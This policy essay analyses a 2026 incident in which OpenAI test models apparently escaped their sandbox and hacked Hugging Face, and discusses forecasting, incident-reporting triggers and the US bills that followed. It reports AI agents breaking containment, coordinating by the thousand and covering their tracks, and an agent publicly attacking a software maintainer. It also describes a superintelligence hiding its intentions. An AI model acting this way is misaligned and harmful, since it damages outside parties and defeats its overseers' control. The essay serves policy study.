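The analogies show that something can begin mildly and end terribly. But they are persuasive largely because doctors have seen millions of cancers and know that early ones often cause few symptoms. Nobody has a record like that for escaped AI systems. Alexander says we can use our ordinary knowledge of how harmful hacking is, plus the fact that AI keeps improving. That seems right, but it leaves open how often an escaped model will do something serious. The first case is some evidence about that. If the first person to catch an unknown virus recovers in two days, doctors should think the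 virus slightly less deadly than they had feared.

The change should be small, though. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 1% or 30% of break-ins by AI models do serious harm, which averages 15.5%. One harmless break-in lowers that average to 13%. To get the overall risk, they multiply the average by the probability that models break into companies at all, which is now 100%. If they had put that probability at 50% beforehand, the overall risk rises from about 8% to 13%, but if they had put it at 95%, the risk falls from 14.7% to 13%. Cowen is therefore right that the net effect could go either way, and someone like Alexander, who was nearly sure that a break-in would happen, should find the incident mildly reassuring.

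I would not lean on that reassurance.

The models were trying to get a better test score, and they happened to attack a company that could handle it. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Evidence about this year's models is also less and less useful for judging their successors. The claim that nobody was harmed needs qualifying too. Another post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face*, gives credit for the detection, containment and disclosure of the attack, but points out that Hugging Face bore the consequences of OpenAI's experiment.

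Alexander's reply to Cowen fits two of the exceptions in his 2024 essay, for near-impossible events and for flawed models, because a single case can refute the claim that AI would never carry out such a break-in. One event, mild or terrible, should count for little in judging how bad such events get, because that depends on the whole range of cases. But the same exceptions also justify many of the people whose reaction puzzled him. Some critics had held that language models only imitate human text and have no goals. That view implied that the break-in should not have happened, so they were right to change their minds.

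### What kind of case was it?

The incident can change forecasts only about events of the same kind, and observers disagreed about what kind it was. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, accepts that there are reasons for concern but thinks people undersell the case for optimism. He imagines testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking and finding that many crash-test dummies die. The analogy is fair for a model tested with some of its safeguards switched off, but this model got out of the test environment and harmed an outside party.

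Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a related point, although he takes the risk of misaligned AI very seriously. Many people he knew were saying the incident proved that current alignment techniques don't work. These techniques are the training meant to make models behave as their developers intend. Shlegeris thought the conclusion didn't follow, because he suspected that OpenAI had never applied such training to some of the models involved. He didn't claim that the training would have prevented the attack, since released models often cheat too. He worried that people on his side would overclaim and then "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Alexander called this a useful reminder but pointed out that Shlegeris's suspicion was still a guess. OpenAI had said only that the model lacked the filters that normally block high-risk hacking.

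Others thought the problem was specific to OpenAI. Fiora Starlight, whom Alexander quotes, argued that the company pushes for raw capability at the expense of its models' values, and that Anthropic does this less. Alexander says the more common view is that all the labs are about equally reckless and OpenAI was unlucky to be first. Anthropic and the UK institute later reported cases suggesting that containment failures, at least, are not unique to OpenAI.

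Some people denied that there was anything to learn. Platformer collected replies from social media users who called the attack a marketing stunt, said that a system without intentions can't go rogue, or attributed it to hacker stories in the training data. The marketing theory is hard to believe because OpenAI lost control of its models for days and Hugging Face went to the police. The other two replies may be true, but they make no difference to a forecast, since a company whose servers are under attack has the same problem whether or not the attacker has intentions, and wherever it got the idea. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, acknowledges many caveats in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* but calls the incident a wake-up call and expects more like it.

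### The argument with Steven Pinker

Alexander also used the incident to defend the best-known thought experiment about misaligned AI, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, killing everyone. He argued that the OpenAI models had likewise done "only what they were told", in a way that nobody wanted. Two months later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) called most AI doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip one.

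The incident shows an AI pursuing its task by means that its makers didn't intend, but it doesn't show that an AI could take over the world. A successful break-in is compatible with Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander's better argument doesn't depend on the incident. His reply to Pinker, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), reviews Pinker's doubts since 2019 that AI would get much more capable, and shows that each new generation of models did. By the standards of Alexander's own 2024 essay, a run of failed predictions should count for more than one dramatic event. Pinker answered in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which attacks the ending of *AI 2027*, where an AI exterminates humanity, and Alexander's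 estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three. The Hugging Face break-in can't do much to settle a disagreement that large.

### Who changed their forecast?

Platformer describes a second wave of alarm after a 91-page report by outside investigators revealed the details in late August. It highlights the reaction of one investigator, Ajeya Cotra, who had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. She found more than a thousand working together, some of them trying to cover their tracks. She concluded that the incident was far more severe than any earlier public case, and that within six months AI agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company.

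Cotra's surprise counts against the idea that only the naive had anything to learn from the incident. She had worried about AI takeover for years and already expected AI to become more capable very quickly, but she was surprised by how ambitious and cooperative the agents were. People can predict that something will happen and still be badly wrong about what it will look like. Alexander had judged the incident unsurprising in July, before most of the details were public.

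Neither Cotra nor Cowen gave probabilities for both before and after the incident, so nobody can check whether they changed their views by the right amount. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, came closest to giving a number. Alexander reckoned in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival rose by a few percentage points that month. It rose because an open letter by employees of AI companies, published a week after OpenAI's admission, made him more hopeful that governments would agree to slow down.

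## What policymakers can do before and after an incident

Kokotajlo grew more hopeful in July because of how people reacted to the break-in. Alexander likewise argued in his 2024 essay that dramatic events let people who already agreed act together. They can do this much better if somebody has already worked out what to do, so most of the useful work for policymakers comes before the incident.

### Before an incident

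Alexander's essay implies that a government should fund precautions based on how often it expects incidents, rather than wait for the next one. Officials who expect an AI model to break into some company every year should already be paying for the investigators and engineers they would hire after an attack to trace it and help the victim.

Officials also need emergency measures drafted in advance. On 12 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, the US Commerce Department decided that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. It issued an export-control order, and the models went offline. In *AI is already too powerful*, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu (2026) objects that the government had to improvise with export controls, which offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong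 time to invent procedure," he writes. Lieu is promoting his own bill, but he is right that the government lacked an intermediate option.

Most existing reporting duties start too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, mostly require developers to report an incident only once it has done harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may never learn of that harm, because it happens somewhere else. Public health has a better rule, which requires countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

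### One trigger, worked through

A trigger is an observable condition, set in advance, that leads to a specified response. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria to decide which AI incidents need an international response. Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls in an excluded field, such as military use. Then they check for three events that call for immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and the developer losing control of the AI. The other criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses.

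The team tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response. In one of the alert cases, an AI coding agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its code. The team classed this as a loss-of-control incident, yet it didn't set off immediate escalation, so a working trigger needs a more exact condition than "loss of control". It might look like this:

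- **Condition:** a model acts on a computer system outside its test environment without its developer's approval.
- **Report:** within 72 hours of any employee finding out, the developer tells a named government office and the system's owner.
- **Response:** the developer suspends that kind of test until an outside reviewer confirms that the hole is closed.
- **Review:** after a year, officials compare the number of reports with the number they expected.

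The deadline would have changed little for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI admitted responsibility two days after it noticed the problem. The trigger would have mattered more for the German wiki, which employees said they had known about for weeks. If the trigger had been "unauthorised access", OpenAI could have argued that using a wiki open to public editing didn't count.

A trigger can also fire too often. At the rate of misbehaviour the UK AI Security Institute found in its hacking test, a company running 5,000 tests would file about 400 reports. At Anthropic's rate, it would probably file none. Officials could exclude failed attempts, but they would still need another method for incidents that turn out to be common.

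Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance for deciding when to respond. Banks expect some fraud, so they track their losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, a single case of a rare and dangerous event would trigger a response, while common events would trigger one if they rose abnormally. This fits well with how much each kind of event should change our estimate of the risk. But nobody can set a normal level without years of data, and AI companies hold most of that data.

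### During and after an incident

The victim of an incident needs help whether or not the incident changes anyone's forecast. Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it and needed an AI model that wouldn't refuse to investigate. Governments could arrange in advance for each AI company to have a contact who must answer victims' questions, and for a list of trusted defenders whose requests the models won't refuse.

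Once the victim is safe, officials can check whether the estimate they wrote down before the incident still holds. If it does, they have no new reason to want stricter rules than they did before, though they may now have the votes to pass the rules they already wanted. The danger is that frightened legislators will pass rules far stronger than anyone would have defended a month earlier.

One protection is to give emergency orders expiry dates. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend an AI model in an emergency. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The Secretary could renew an order only on new findings and would have to lift it when the risk had passed.

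### When disasters have led to action

The political scientist John Kingdon explained sudden policy change as the meeting of three streams: people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. Together they open a policy window, which usually closes soon. A disaster makes people recognise the problem and sometimes helps make the politics favourable, but it can't supply a proposal.

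After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators rewrote their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry founded its own inspection body. No treaty followed, because the damage stayed inside the United States, which could fix the faults itself.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident spread fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after Swedish workers detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, employed people who could draft a treaty, and had the Soviet Union as a member. Nuclear plant operators also set up a worldwide version of the inspection body that Americans created after Three Mile Island.

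The 2011 Fukushima accident got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, so severity alone evidently doesn't determine the policy response. One likely reason for the weaker response is that governments had closed the most obvious gaps in international law after Chernobyl, 25 years earlier.

The ozone hole was a discovery rather than an accident. Chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, but manufacturers delayed regulation for a decade. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then a United Nations body had prepared the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes it could sell at a profit.

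COVID-19 did far more damage than any of these. Governments took over three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States, and it has no enforcement power. They already had the World Health Organization, but they disagreed about the virus's origin and put their own populations first.

These examples suggest that preparation and shared interests matter more than the size of the shock. But they can't be used to estimate how often warning shots lead to reform, because they aren't a random sample of disasters. People who write about AI policy picked them because they are well documented, have clear dates and had different outcomes, and a near miss that led to nothing is much less likely to become a famous example. Anyone following Alexander's advice on reference classes would want a fuller list of disasters and near misses before estimating the chance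 of reform.

### Would an AI-assisted pandemic work as a warning?

Sceptics of warning shots have proposed eight conditions that an event would have to meet to bring about effective limits on AI. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help is a natural case to check against them, because people often imagine it as the event that would finally make governments act.

| Condition | An AI-assisted pandemic |
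|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Uncertain: models match top virologists on some tests, but they didn't help novices in the laboratory trial |
| It comes early enough to act on | Uncertain: governments would be busy with the disease while AI development continued |
| It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| It is sudden | Yes |
| Its audience did not expect it | Yes, for most people |
| People blame AI for it | Probably not |
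| It turns them against further AI development | Probably not |
| A good response is ready | Depends on what policymakers have prepared |

Attribution is the biggest problem. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and it would be harder to prove that a chatbot had helped someone make a virus, since the virus might show no trace of it. An AI company could search its records if it had kept them, but it might not be willing to share what it found. A careful attacker would split the work among several accounts, or use a downloadable model that leaves no records with any company. Governments could make attribution more likely to succeed by requiring companies now to keep conversations about dangerous pathogens for some years, though this would reduce users' privacy.

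Even if investigators proved the link, the public might not turn against AI. Doctors would be using AI to design vaccines, and governments could reasonably decide that they needed better pandemic defences more than limits on AI. They might not build the defences either. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and most countries have done surprisingly little since to prepare for another pandemic.

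### The case for and against waiting

If millions of deaths might not be enough to prompt action, waiting for a warning shot before acting seems rash. The first AI catastrophe could also kill everyone. Alexander has said that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would try to avoid giving a warning shot. A failed attempt would alert the people it needed to surprise. Warnings will therefore probably come mainly from weaker or clumsier systems, and a lack of incidents once AI is more capable would be poor evidence of safety.

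The writer Gwern argues that people have to be persuaded that an incident was a warning shot. The July break-in supports this, since observers drew opposite conclusions from it. Somebody has to investigate an incident and explain it before it can change policy.

Many people who work on AI policy believe that governments act only after demonstrated harm, and some privately hope for a moderate disaster. One reply is that ordinary disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait for a Chernobyl because it was unlikely to kill them personally, but an AI catastrophe might kill everybody. If politicians understood this, they would treat it like a threat of war. Governments can recognize such a danger in advance, as they did with nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

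The nuclear example shows that governments can act on a danger before it has killed anyone, but it is much weaker evidence that they will choose restraint. Governments understood the danger early, and several responded by trying to build the bomb first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, then built thousands of warheads. Politicians who come to see AI as a matter of life and death may race as readily as they cooperate.

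### Which laws were already on the way?

Two bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. At least one was already well under way, though the timing makes both look like reactions to the break-in.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that already included incident reporting and compulsory outside audits. In the same week, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, President Trump signed an executive order that signalled a turn toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security. Lawmakers and the White House had therefore begun to act before anyone outside the companies knew that models were breaking out.

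The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, kept the draft's provisions on the most advanced models. It cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, added the emergency power to suspend a model, and dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, so its drafters must have written most of it before they knew that OpenAI was responsible. The break-in did help the bill's sponsors argue for it. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cites that week's escape as exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept secret.

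Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control" of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reads this as covering any escape from a test environment, though the bill doesn't define the phrase and the post asks its sponsors to. The emergency power, by contrast, requires an imminent risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have led to a report but no shutdown, which seems about right for a first case that did no major damage.

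The bill has weak points. Officials would have no power to demand documents, so they would depend on what the company chose to tell them. The bill would also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

The other bill, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a slowdown or shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and that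 it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have applied to it.

Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a compulsory shutdown capability. It gives no date for the poll, but the press release came out only two days after OpenAI's admission, so the pollsters had probably asked the question before then. In that case, voters already supported the idea, and the break-in gave politicians an occasion to act on it, much as Alexander's account would predict. A June poll, reported in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, found that majorities in both Obernolte's and Trahan's districts opposed weakening state AI laws. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether the break-in changed anyone's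 mind.

### The window in Congress

*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September. Instead, a second surge of attention came that month without an accident, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes the alarm that followed.

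Insiders had been giving similar warnings for years, so Coxon's resignation gave a well-informed person little reason to change a forecast. But it got people talking about the subject at the same time, which is all that Alexander's coordination mechanism requires. This suggests that campaigners don't have to wait for an accident.

Neither surge produced a law. In mid-September, lawmakers were quick to express concern but had no bill with enough support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut". By the end of September, the only measure that could plausibly pass was a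 relatively weak one about AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

In Kingdon's terms, the politics were the main obstacle, but the proposals were also less ready than they looked. Lieu wanted the Department of Homeland Security to control the off switch, the FRONTIER Act would give that power to Commerce, and the Republican senator John Kennedy wanted to leave it with the companies. Legislators also disagreed about whether federal rules should replace stricter state ones. A group that had settled these questions in the spring would have been much better prepared in July.

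### Companies and regulators moved sooner

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that had encouraged Kokotajlo, came out before the end of July. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the second pause to a new incident in which a research model had gained limited internet access. The company now keeps its most advanced training off the live internet. These are real changes, and they came within weeks, but OpenAI made them voluntarily and could reverse them.

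The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used its existing powers to investigate. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed its inquiry in October. The inquiry began that summer, but that date is too imprecise to show that the break-in caused it. The inquiry still shows the advantage of having legal authority before an incident, because the agency could demand documents while Congress was still arguing about who should receive reports.

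At the end of November, Lieu's bill was still in committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted to pass the bill before the new Congress met in January. Trahan had published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws than the FRONTIER Act, but no new bill text had followed. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress want heavier AI regulation, but that anything they pass will have to survive a presidential veto.
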